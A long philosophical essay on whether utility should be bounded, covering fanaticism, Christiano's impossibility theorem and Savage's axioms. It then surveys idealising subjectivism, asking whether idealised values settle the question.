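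A lower bound on utility is harder to accept than an upper bound. Suppose an agent's utility for n lives of pure misery is −n/(n + k), with k = 10^100, and it must choose between 10^105 such lives for certain and a gamble with a 99.99% chance of 3↑↑↑3 of them and a 0.01% chance of none. The agent takes the gamble, because its expected utility is about −0.9999, while the certain option's is about −0.99999. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower bound, because extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Someone who agrees could keep only the upper bound, but their utility would then be unbounded, and the proofs below would apply to it with good and bad exchanged.

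### Ancient Egypt

The bounded agent values one more life at about k/(n + k)^2 when n lives already exist. That is 10^−100 in a nearly empty universe and 10^−110 in one with 10^105 lives, which is ten billion times less. So the value of saving someone today depends on how many people have ever lived, including people nobody can now affect. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* bases one of its main arguments on this dependence. The argument updates an objection by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought it absurd that research into ancient Egypt could bear on what we should do now.

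For practical purposes, the agent can ignore the Egyptians. When k is 10^100, a few hundred million of them change the value of a life by less than one part in 10^91. Even a vast unknown population elsewhere would not change most decisions, because it shrinks the differences in utility between options by nearly the same factor. With the bounded function 1 − e^(−n/k), the factor is exactly the same. If m lives exist regardless of what the agent does, every difference in utility is multiplied by e^(−m/k), so the ranking of options doesn't change.

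Beckstead and Thomas found a version that this reply doesn't cover, in which the lives you can't affect exist only in some of the possible states of the world. Suppose a distant galaxy contains n good lives with probability p and is otherwise empty. You can create lives in our own galaxy, in one of two ways:

| | State with probability p | State with probability q | Any other state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
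| Distant galaxy contains | n | 0 | 0 |
| Option B creates | 0 | n | 0 |
| Option C creates | N | 0 | 0 |

Let q be a trillionth of p, and let N be at least a trillion times n. Option C then creates at least a trillion times as many lives as B, with a trillion times the probability. But with n = 10^113, the agent with u(n) = n/(n + k) values C at no more than p × 10^−13, because the distant galaxy already puts the agent's utility within 10^−13 of its upper bound. The agent values B at about p × 10^−12, so it chooses B.

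One reason to choose B is that it puts life into a universe that would otherwise have none. Someone who cares above all that good lives exist somewhere might well sacrifice a lot for that. But a trillion-to-one difference in probability is a very large sacrifice, and most people would want to know why the distant galaxy should affect the decision at all.

A ceiling doesn't even protect the agent from long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the historians of a utopia have good evidence that life was excellent in the past, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. Suppose that the agent puts the chance of a conspiracy at one in a million, and that the good history would contain 10^105 lives and the bad one almost none worth counting. An extra life is worth ten billion times more if there was a conspiracy. Creating one life that will exist only if there was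 a conspiracy is therefore worth as much to the agent as creating about ten thousand lives in the world it almost certainly lives in.

### "Not up for grabs"

The philosopher Vann McGee argued that people need bounded utility, because otherwise a bookmaker could lead them into a sure loss over an infinite series of bets. Yudkowsky answered that the utility function is "not up for grabs" and that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". To support this, he said there is no number N for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years.

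Setting the utility of immediate death at zero, and writing g for a googolplex, his preference amounts to

0.8 × [u(forever) − u(N)] ≥ 0.000001 × [u(N) − u(g)], for every N.

Suppose u(N) levels off and living forever is worth exactly the limit that u(N) approaches. As N grows, the left side of the inequality shrinks to zero while the right side grows, so the inequality fails for some N. Yudkowsky concluded that his utility must be unbounded. But a reader pointed out that this assumes living forever is worth no more than the limit. If never dying has some extra value, say u(forever) = 1 while u(N) only approaches 0.9, the left side never drops below 0.08 and the inequality holds even though utility is bounded.

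Unbounded utility for finite lifespans leads to a worse problem for Yudkowsky. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent who would rather live forever than for any finite time must prefer any chance of living forever, however small, to any finite life. Such an agent would trade any guaranteed finite life for the same small chance of a long enough finite one, and living forever is better still. Yudkowsky would then have to give up a guaranteed googolplex years for one chance in 3↑↑↑3 of immortality, a trade that many people who share his love of life would refuse. The sense that more life is always better doesn't require unbounded utility anyway, since utility can keep rising with lifespan and still stay below a ceiling.

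### Reckless, timid or intransitive

In the Lifespan Dilemma, each small step seems appealing, but the steps lead to an outcome that seems horrifying. Beckstead and Thomas turned a similar story into a theorem that applies to every kind of theory, including those that don't use expected utility.

In one story, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999^2, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is worth 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

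The general argument starts with a guaranteed payoff of any size. If a theory isn't timid, some larger payoff makes up for a slightly lower probability at each step. A finite number of steps brings the probability from 1 down to any level above zero. If betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the guaranteed payoff, which makes the theory reckless. So every theory has to be reckless, timid or intransitive.

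When a bounded agent stops making exchanges depends on its utility function. Let u(y) = y/(y + k) for y years of life, with k equal to a million years. This agent makes nine exchanges and keeps a ticket for a billion years that works 99.1% of the time. Stopping there seems very sensible, but the agent's reason is hard to believe. It refuses the tenth exchange because no number of years could make up for a further 0.1% drop in the chance that the ticket works. A logarithmic agent makes about a thousand exchanges at these terms and ends up with a 37% chance of survival, but it would continue if the devil raised the lifespans faster.

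The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) by arguing that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can put it aside, without being irrational, when it gives bad results at huge stakes. That may be good advice to someone holding the devil's ticket. But if idealised values don't follow the theory at huge stakes, they have no utility function there that could be bounded or unbounded.

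### Arguments for recklessness

Wilkinson would rather be reckless, or "fanatical" in his terms. He asks you to imagine giving $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research on running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He finds it as counterintuitive as anyone that the research could be the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. But he defends this conclusion, and the same conclusion for finitely many lives, because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

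Another of his complaints is that anyone who avoids recklessness must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure differently at different scales or react absurdly to tiny differences in probability. The bounded agent does the first. It prefers a 10% chance of 100 lives to one life for certain, but prefers 10^100 lives for certain to a 10% chance of 10^102. Mennen expected nearly everyone to share that second preference, so people's intuitions don't all count against treating scales differently.

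Wilkinson adds that people who avoid recklessness will often fail to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more. An agent that maximises a bounded utility function doesn't have this problem. The expected utility it assigns to a gamble now is the average of the expected utilities it would assign after learning each thing it might learn, so if it would prefer one gamble to another whatever it learned, it already does.

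A more recent argument, from Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism*, is harder for the bounded agent to answer. A volcano is about to destroy two islands, a small one with n people and a large one with m, and you have one rescue boat. It is certain to reach the small island if you send it there, but would reach the large one only with probability p. Suppose first that you know who all the people are but have no idea who is on which island. Each person then has a chance n/(n + m) of being on the small island, so heading there gives everybody that chance of survival. Heading for the large island gives everybody a chance of p × m/(n + m). If pm is greater than n, the second chance is higher for everybody, so heading for the large island seems the better choice.

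Now suppose you do know who is where. The same number of people survive in each state of the sea as before, and it shouldn't matter which people they are. So heading for the large island is still better, and this holds for any p above zero, provided m is large enough.

If the small island has 10^100 people, the large one has 10^102, and the chance of reaching the large one is 10%, the agent with k = 10^100 heads for the small island. Each person then has about a 1% chance of survival instead of about 10%. An agent that claims to care about these people has picked the option that is worse for every one of them, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. Mennen's opening case uses the same numbers, but there the gamble was about whether people would ever exist, so no existing person stood to lose a chance of survival. A ceiling on the value of creating lives is therefore easier to defend than a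 ceiling on the value of saving them.

Kowalczyk thinks some unease about long shots is justified even if recklessness is correct. Suppose an expert says your donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If that probability could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so you can't be sure the donation beats saving one life for certain. This explains hesitation about a particular offer, but not the feeling that no offer could be good enough, because for any fixed chance above zero, a large enough prize makes up for the margin of error.

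His argument runs into trouble when the number of people has no limit. An infinite row of people is in danger, and there are two ways to help:

| Probability | Plan 1 saves | Plan 2 saves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | the first person | the second person |
| 2/9 | the first two | the next two |
| 4/27 | the first four | the next four |
| and so on | | |

Both plans save the same number of people in every state, so if it doesn't matter who is saved, the plans are equally good. But everyone has a better chance of surviving under Plan 1. The first person is certain to survive instead of certain to die, the second has a 2/3 chance instead of 1/3, the third and fourth have 4/9 instead of 2/9, and everyone after them also has twice the chance. So the principles that supported recklessness contradict each other.

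### Christiano's theorem

The expected number of people each plan saves is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game. In 2022 the researcher Paul Christiano showed that games of this kind cause a contradiction for unbounded preferences in general. His theorem doesn't assume that preferences are complete or transitive, or that a utility function exists. It concerns a relation "<" between lotteries, where A < B means that B is better, and shows that three conditions can't all hold:

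- **Antisymmetry.** It is never the case that A < B and B < A.
- **Dominance.** Take two lists of lotteries, A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, …, and a list of probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. If Aᵢ < Bᵢ for every i, then p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … < p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + …
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is a baseline Z and an endless series of outcomes G₁, G₂, G₃, …, each more than twice as good as the one before. In terms of lotteries, Z < ½Z + ½G₁, and Gᵢ < ½Z + ½Gᵢ₊₁ for every i.

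For a linear agent, Z could be no lives and Gᵢ could be 3^i lives. For a logarithmic agent, Gᵢ has to grow faster, for example as 10^(3^i) lives. The agent with u(n) = n/(n + k) has no such series, because once its utility reaches one half, nothing is more than twice as good.

The proof uses a single lottery:

L = ½Z + ¼G₁ + ⅛G₂ + (1/16)G₃ + …

1. By unbounded utilities, Z is worse than ½Z + ½G₁, G₁ is worse than ½Z + ½G₂, G₂ is worse than ½Z + ½G₃, and so on.
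2. Replace every prize in L with the better lottery from line 1. This gives M = ½(½Z + ½G₁) + ¼(½Z + ½G₂) + ⅛(½Z + ½G₃) + …
3. By dominance, L < M.
4. Multiply out M. The total probability of Z is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. The probability of G₁ is ¼, that of G₂ is ⅛, and so on. So M is the same lottery as L.
5. Therefore L < L, which antisymmetry rules out.

For a linear agent, L has infinite expected utility. Improving every prize leaves it infinite, so comparing expected utilities doesn't rank the improved lottery above L, even though dominance requires that ranking.

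The consequences are worse when both goods and harms are unlimited. Suppose a lottery saves 1 life with probability ½, loses 3 with probability ¼, saves 9 with probability ⅛, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair is a net loss (½ − ¾ = −¼, then 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16). If we instead leave the first result, a gain, on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, each pair is a net gain (−¾ + 9/8 = 3/8 for the first pair). To a linear agent, the lottery is therefore both a mixture of parts that are all worse than nothing and a mixture of parts that are all better than nothing. Here Christiano needs only a weaker form of dominance, on which a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse.

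An argument by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs shows a problem with dropping dominance. Suppose your future is a St. Petersburg game, with a finite result but infinite expected utility. An honest genie offers to tell you the result, and will pester you until you either listen or pay him $50 to leave. You know that if you listen, he will then offer to swap the result for a fresh play of the same game for $100. Whatever the result is, it will be finite, so you will accept. Listening therefore leaves you with a fresh play and $100 less, which is worse than keeping the original game and losing $50. So you pay the genie $50 to avoid hearing true information that he offered for free. Wilkinson says that people who avoid recklessness fail to rank gambles as they know they would if they learned more, and here an agent with unbounded utility fails in the same way.

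### Why Savage's axioms require a bound

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. In his system, you choose between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Any such assignment counts as an act, even one with infinitely many consequences. Peter Fishburn later proved that Savage's seven postulates imply bounded utility, and credited Savage with the essential idea.

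Three facts about the system are enough to see why. It ranks acts that have finitely many consequences by expected utility. If you improve an act's consequence in an event of positive probability and leave the rest alone, the act gets better. And by the seventh postulate, if you prefer an act f to every single consequence that g might have, then f is at least as good as g. (The postulate also applies in reverse, and within any event.)

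Suppose utility is unbounded and the states of the world are divided into events with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Let f be an act whose consequence in the nth event has a utility of at least 2^n, with each consequence better than the last. For any N, let f_N be the act that matches f in the first N events and has f's least good consequence in all the others. This act has finitely many consequences and an expected utility above N, and by the seventh postulate f is at least as good as f_N. Since N can be arbitrarily large, f is better than every individual consequence.

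Next let g be the same as f except for a better consequence in the first event. Then g is better than f, so it too is better than every consequence. But each act is then better than every consequence of the other, so by the seventh postulate each is at least as good as the other. This contradicts g being better than f, so utility must have a ceiling. The same argument with good and bad exchanged shows that utility also has a floor.

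Other systems allow unbounded utility, but with a drawback. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane work with the approach of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, and find that someone with coherent preferences can't always be indifferent between two gambles with the same chances of the same prizes. For example, let S be a St. Petersburg game, and flip a separate fair coin. Gamble X pays 2 on heads and twice S on tails, and gamble Y does the reverse. X, Y and S all pay 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, and so on. But X + Y always equals 2S + 2, so the advantages of X over S and of Y over S must add up to 2. At least one of them must therefore be better than S, even though it has the same prizes and probabilities.

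*Utility need not be bounded*, an essay on LessWrong, argues instead that the axioms are at fault. It accepts that Fishburn's result is mathematically correct, and takes it as a sign that Savage handled infinite gambles carelessly. A summary of the proposed repair, also called *Utility need not be bounded*, compares acts to functions on the number line. The area under a function is a good measure of its size, but not every function has a well-defined area. The revised axioms allow everything that Savage's do, as well as unbounded utility, and the St. Petersburg arguments no longer work.

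### Which lotteries are there?

Scott Garrabrant and Nate Soares, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar objection to Christiano's theorem. The proof depends on the lottery L being available to compare with others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only requires that you can mix finitely many lotteries, and it doesn't guarantee that an infinite mixture like L is available.

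Lotteries can still have infinitely many results. For example, a lottery could give 2^n lives with probability 3/4^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It has no largest prize, but its expected number of lives is 3 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3. Garrabrant thought unbounded utility basically acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough, as they are here. If you allow exactly the lotteries with finite expected utility, mixing any two of them gives another allowed lottery, and L is excluded.

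Christiano answered that we can't choose our uncertainty to suit our preferences. He thinks universes with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants are only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours. Since 3↑↑↑3 is vastly larger than 2^1000, if value grows with population, such universes dominate the expected value of anything that might affect them, and still larger universes dominate those. To keep the expectation finite, you would need to be almost perfectly certain that the universe isn't that big. He has never heard anyone seriously argue for perfect confidence that the world isn't huge, though he has heard people argue for confidence that it is.

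A construction supports him for one well-known way of assigning probabilities, in which a hypothesis's probability halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. If your utility can be computed and has no upper bound, a program can pick a target of 2^n with probability 1/2^n, then search through possible outcomes until it finds one with at least that much utility. The program has a fixed length, so the world it describes has a fixed probability above zero, and your actual expectations already include a St. Petersburg game.

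A leverage penalty doesn't help much against Christiano's argument. The penalty makes it improbable that you in particular hold the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people, but the argument is about how many people exist. They may all be in ordinary situations, such as eating a sandwich, and making choices that resemble yours.

Soares granted that this shifted his view a little. He was happy to use probabilities for whether the shop has milk, but less happy to use them for which mathematical structure the universe is, and he suspected that the mistake might be treating whole universes as outcomes. If he is right, the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework works for ordinary decisions but may not extend to cosmic ones. Unbounded utility would then escape Christiano's proof only because the theory no longer covered lotteries over entire universes, which are where a bound would matter most.

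Allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes doesn't easily avoid the impossibility proofs either. Christiano wonders in what sense all the other outcomes would then exist. If you might face any of infinitely many decisions in your life, then your parents already faced an infinite mixture of the results of those decisions when they decided how to raise you.

### What a contradiction does to the intuitions

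Christiano thinks the easiest way to avoid his theorem is to give up unbounded utilities, but adds that unboundedness is "just a statement about our preferences", so it isn't clear that we can reject it. This is close to Yudkowsky's reply to McGee. If someone would give up any good for a small chance of something sufficiently better, a proof that this preference is inconvenient gives them no reason to change it.

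But dominance is also a statement about our preferences. Most people who say that no amount of life is enough would also say that improving every possible prize improves a lottery. The theorem shows that they can't act on both attitudes if infinite mixtures are possible, and "not up for grabs" applies equally to both. The slogan would settle the matter for someone who already had a consistent utility function and knew what it was. Yudkowsky's evidence about his own utility function is a preference that covers every possible N, but nobody has faced more than a handful of choices about lifespans. One reader of Christiano's proof doubted that people who claim unbounded utility are describing how they make decisions, since they don't behave as if their expected utilities diverge.

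Christiano's concession matters less for idealised values than it seems to. If idealising someone's values includes making them consistent, it means dropping at least one of the conflicting attitudes. The theorem doesn't show which one, but it is a reason to treat the feeling that more is always proportionally better as one piece of evidence among several, rather than as fixed in advance.

Christiano also claims that intuitions which contradict each other lose credibility even if the case that exposes the contradiction can never occur. Suppose you have a strong sense that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and then discover that B is impossible. Your remaining preferences are consistent, but you have still learned that your sense of what is better wasn't tracking a consistent ranking, unless it was somehow responding to the fact that B was impossible. He doubts that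 this exception applies to unbounded utility, because his own intuition that doubling the size of the world is worth a 1% risk surely isn't responding to some deep fact about which infinite lotteries exist.

An intuition that leads to a contradiction does seem to lose some credibility, but how much depends on where the contradiction arises. For example, it seems obvious that a whole is larger than any of its parts, yet the even numbers pair off exactly with all the whole numbers, which suggests that there are just as many of them. This doesn't make anyone trust the intuition less for finite collections, such as a flock of sheep. In Christiano's proof, each comparison in the series G₁, G₂, … is between finite lotteries, and so is each single replacement in line 2. The contradiction arises only when infinitely many replacements are made at once. One could therefore keep the intuition for finite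 lotteries and attribute the contradiction to extending dominance to infinite ones.

How much confidence each claim loses also depends on how plausible the claims were to begin with. Suppose antisymmetry is certain, and you are 60% confident that your values are unbounded and independently 90% confident in dominance. Learning that they can't both be true lowers your confidence in unboundedness to 0.6 × 0.1/0.46, or about 13%, but your confidence in dominance only to 78%. If you had started at 90% for both, each would drop to 47%. If, in the first example, you also think there is a 50% chance that Garrabrant and Soares are right that the infinite mixture isn't available, your confidence in unboundedness falls only to 45%. These starting figures are invented, but they show that the size of the update depends heavily on whether L is a real lottery.

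The same standard applies to the refusal intuition. People find each of the devil's exchanges attractive, find the final ticket terrible, and think that "better than" is transitive. These reactions also contradict each other, and the contradiction needs only finitely many lotteries with finitely many results, so denying that infinite mixtures exist does not remove it. If conflict with other strong intuitions weakens the evidence from the love of life without limit, it also weakens the evidence from the refusal intuition, and the rescue case weakens the latter further. The infinite proofs are then additional evidence against unboundedness for anyone who accepts the lotteries they use.

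Christiano finds a bound on utility easy to accept, because a universe twice the size doesn't generally seem twice as important to him. Soares finds a bound counterintuitive, because it means caring less about each person if they live in a large universe. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that no amount of philosophical progress would resolve the inconsistency for people who feel strongly that some larger universe is always far more important than the last.

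## What idealised values are and why they might have authority

Christiano's theorem may mean that people who think more is always far better have to give up either that attitude or dominance. They want both, so asking them what they want won't settle which to give up. It is natural to ask instead which one they would keep if they knew more and thought about it for long enough.

According to idealising subjectivism, what a person would value under ideal conditions determines what they should value. In its general form, the view is that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it under those conditions. Their idealised valuing is what makes it good. Alternatively, anybody with perfect information might come to recognise some good that was there all along, in which case their idealised values would match what is good without making it good.

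### Where present wants go wrong

In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. His desire is strong, but he has no good reason to act on it. The philosopher David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, similarly imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be miserable. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something good, as when someone who would love pineapple has no wish to try it because they have never tasted it.

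Other wants conflict with each other even when no facts are missing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was drawn to idealising subjectivism before becoming one of its critics, describes a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and so keeps paying to swap tickets. Another of his characters thinks it wrong to let a child drown to protect an expensive suit but fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and sees no moral difference between the two choices.

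Wants also change with what a person happens to have in mind. Carlsmith describes someone about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano who would give the money to a malaria charity instead if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. A week later, when the image has faded, he may well want the piano again.

The refusal intuition could have any of these faults. You might turn the stranger down because you picture a googolplex of people as a very large crowd. You might also believe that each life matters as much as the last, which is hard to reconcile with refusing. And you might refuse today, but feel some pull towards paying after an evening spent considering the arguments. Only the first fault resembles the glass of petrol, where understanding the object better corrects the mistake. Carlsmith suspects that idealising subjectivism owes some of its appeal to such easy cases. It is harder to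 turn conflicting attitudes into one consistent set of values, but that is the task that matters for whether utility has a ceiling.

### What each theory idealises

The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who held that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one, moral considerations aside, that option is better for them. Later in the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick wrote about what someone would desire if they could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what getting it would be like. More recent theories differ in what they correct about a person and in which of the corrected person's attitudes they count.

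The philosopher Richard Brandt asked which of people's existing desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. Loeb (1995) summarises this as exposing a desire to as much criticism from facts and logic as possible. On Brandt's theory, a settled wish to keep the five dollars at any stakes would be rational if it survived, however odd it looked to other people.

In Peter Railton's two-level theory, a person's good is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of them would want their actual self to want. Murphy (1999) points out that Sidgwick and Brandt don't include this second level of wanting. The second level helps when the two selves need different things. If you are lost in a forest, your fully informed self knows the way out and doesn't need a map, but would want you to want one. Railton also requires full information, whereas Brandt requires only established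 facts.

A fully informed self knows whether the stranger making the offer is lying. If he is, it will want you to keep your money, but you can't learn from this how much it values a googolplex of lives. To learn the shape of its utility function, you would have to ask which gambles it would want someone as ignorant as you to accept. The intuition that you should refuse is about a choice under uncertainty. Full information removes that uncertainty, so a theory that idealises only information needs some way to put it back.

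*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The definition leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel, Lewis wanted the ideal person to imagine things with complete accuracy, but didn't require them to know every truth. If "we" means all of humanity, the question of whether utility is bounded has one answer for everyone. If it means the speaker and people like the speaker, Mennen's utility might be bounded and Yudkowsky's unbounded.

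In the same symposium, Smith (1989) offered a similar theory of rightness in particular. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he put more weight on reasoning than on imagination, arguing that people gain and lose basic desires mainly by asking whether their desires can form a systematically justified whole. Someone reasoning this way might give up the refusal intuition, or the love of life without limit, because it fits badly with everything else they care about.

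Yudkowsky's version is extrapolated volition. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, it extends a person's present way of deciding by adding more knowledge, more arguments considered, more self-understanding and some more self-control. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed it as a goal for an artificial intelligence. In its first example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. In a less obvious case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

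Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolation can go badly, which he calls spread, muddle and distance, and all three could arise here. Fred's extrapolated values have spread if chance events along the way could make them either bounded or unbounded. They have muddle if he would regret both paying the stranger and refusing. The verdict would be at a long distance from him if his extrapolated self had a reason for paying that present-day Fred couldn't follow at all.

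None of these theories can define "ideal" in a way that assumes the answer. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, says that a subjectivist's idealisation has to be procedural. It can require accurate forecasts or internal coherence, but it shouldn't presuppose that some things are worthier of desire than others. Anyone who says that an ideal person would obviously care a million times as much about a million lives as about one is assuming linear utility from the start.

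Coherence is harder to classify as procedural, because if it includes Savage's postulates, then no coherent person has unbounded utility. The postulates allow people to value any particular thing, but exclude values on which good outcomes keep getting better without limit. Someone with such values could fairly complain that the procedure ruled them out in advance.

### Can one mind compare every life?

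Sidgwick's perfect forecast may be impossible. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all your possible lives. This view would include, for example, how things look to you after choosing a religious life and after choosing various secular ones.

In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains the difficulty by contrasting the choice of how to live with the choice of an ice cream. Eating liquorice rather than peach doesn't change your tastes. But someone deciding whether to live attentively and sympathetically or to stay stubbornly oblivious to other people is also deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives from the inside, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that it would have no stable personality left to prefer one. Sobel had raised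 the related problem that once you have experienced one of your possible first kisses, you can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

Norlin replies that these puzzles don't prove such an adviser impossible, and that they affect only theories that require the adviser to know everything. A theory could instead require only the knowledge the person is capable of having. Other subjectivists avoid the need for anyone to hold two lives in mind at once. They assess each life separately by how many of its desires were fulfilled and how strong those desires were, and then compare the totals.

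These repairs could lead to different answers about the stranger. No human can vividly appreciate a googolplex of lives, so a refusal that depends on not appreciating them might survive idealisation under Norlin's suggestion, though it might not under full information.

But relying on full appreciation could make the size of an ideal adviser's memory put a ceiling on utility, which would be strange. Suppose that an outcome's utility depends only on how strongly the adviser reacts on fully imagining it. A mind with finite memory has finitely many possible states, and so finitely many possible reactions, one of which is the strongest. No outcome can have more utility than that reaction gives it, however much the adviser cares about people. To avoid this ceiling, the adviser's mind would have to keep growing forever, or it would have to value large populations by a rule, such as counting every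 life equally, without imagining them. An ordinary person can already state that rule, so the adviser's powers of imagination would add nothing to it.

Rosati has another objection, which applies even if the ideal adviser is possible. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want one. Similarly, an adviser may need great empathy to understand everyone your choices affect, and that empathy may give it concerns you don't share. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's motivations include their ideals about what kind of person to be. If you wish you cared about strangers as much as a more empathetic self would, that self's concerns aren't alien to you. But this answer doesn't cover people who have no such wish. An adviser who felt for every one of a googolplex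 people might want them to pay the stranger, and they could still ask why that should matter to them.

### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists have no principled reason to prefer idealised desires to the ones people have. His main comparison is with charging a watch's battery before checking the time, which makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading made it the correct time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, improving a person's desires makes sense if there is a right answer that doesn't depend on desires, but subjectivists deny that there is one.

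Sobel presents the challenge as a dilemma. Subjectivists who rely on actual desires have a clear rationale, but their theory implies that one should drink the petrol. Those who rely on idealised desires get better answers, but seem to have chosen the idealisation because it produces answers they already believed. Enoch also considers the reply that people ordinarily trust their desires more after imagining an option vividly. He thinks the best explanation is that they take value to exist independently of their desires. He concedes that subjectivists are in a better position if they admit to revising the ordinary notion of value, and Sobel notes that Brandt, Railton, Williams and Lewis all wrote in that spirit.

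Sobel answers the challenge with another ice cream example. To find out which flavour you like best, a careful tester would cleanse your palate between samples, keep you equally hungry and vary the order. The test could be double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards a particular flavour. The facts the test has to get right are about what each flavour is like to eat, and your liking still settles which is best for you. He argues that desires deserve more authority when they rest on an accurate picture of the thing desired, because a desire that rests on a false picture is for the thing as the person imagines it, not as it is.

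He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that wouldn't leave them feeling alienated from it, but you needn't feel alienated from butter pecan ice cream just because you haven't yet found out that you like it. Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer gives subjectivists a reason to distrust a refusal that depends on picturing a googolplex of people as a crowd, but it does less to support the demand for consistency. In the Allais choices, people know what $2,400 is and what the odds are, and many still choose in a way that no utility function allows. Their desires are already for the options as they are, and a better forecast wouldn't change that. A subjectivist therefore needs some other reason to say that their idealised values satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.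 One such reason could be that authoritative desires are those of a more rational person. Sobel considers a similar rationale, that accurate information makes a person's desires more rational, but sets it aside because he doesn't think subjectivists have had it in mind. An appeal to rationality would be more useful than Sobel's own answer for the question of a ceiling, because without consistency there may be no utility function that could have a ceiling.

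### Which idealisation?

Carlsmith's objections start from a difference between people and a simple robot with "maximise paperclips" written in its memory. You could give the robot more knowledge and check that its goal stayed the same, but a person has no such record to check. Their values are supposed to be whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can use those values to tell whether the idealisation went wrong.

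Idealisation could take a person's values a long way from where they started. Carlsmith thinks that a version of him with full information would be more like a god than like a well-travelled version of himself. He imagines this self with a brain the size of a galaxy, wanting to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. It tells him that the patterns are a little like happiness and probably not conscious. It also warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has lost its way.

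A more everyday case is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehood or bad logic. An altruist would regard the book as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterwards. The same could be true of a persuasive enough essay in favour of paying the stranger.

Carlsmith first asks whether some procedure is the right one regardless of anyone's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, but it may leave the result indeterminate, because the same person might end up with different values depending on which books they read first. Full information also doesn't settle how much weight they should give to simple principles versus their judgements about cases when looking for reflective equilibrium. That weighting could decide whether their utility is bounded, because linear utility is a simple principle and refusing the stranger is a judgement about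 a case.

A person's own attitudes may not settle which procedure to use, because people can be as divided about how to reflect as about what to value. Carlsmith also sees no obvious reason why a wish about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves, or why consistency should be a fixed requirement instead of one value among others, though he thinks there is more to say in favour of consistency. And if you treat your present preferences about reflection as final, you can't be wrong about them, yet people do reconsider a method of reflection when they see that it would make them give up something they cherish.

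Asking which procedure your idealised self would choose is circular, because the answer depends on how you idealise yourself. Requiring your idealised self to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't help, since someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips may be very glad of the brainwashing. Any particular stopping point also looks arbitrary. Suppose your values are whatever ten copies of you would conclude in a thousand years, with another ten checking every step. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and compares the exercise to a contest to name the largest number.

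One of his readers suggested moving in small steps, each of which the previous self would approve. This is a sensible start, but the Lifespan Dilemma is a reason for caution. There, too, every step looks good to the person taking it, yet the steps lead somewhere that person would have refused to go directly.

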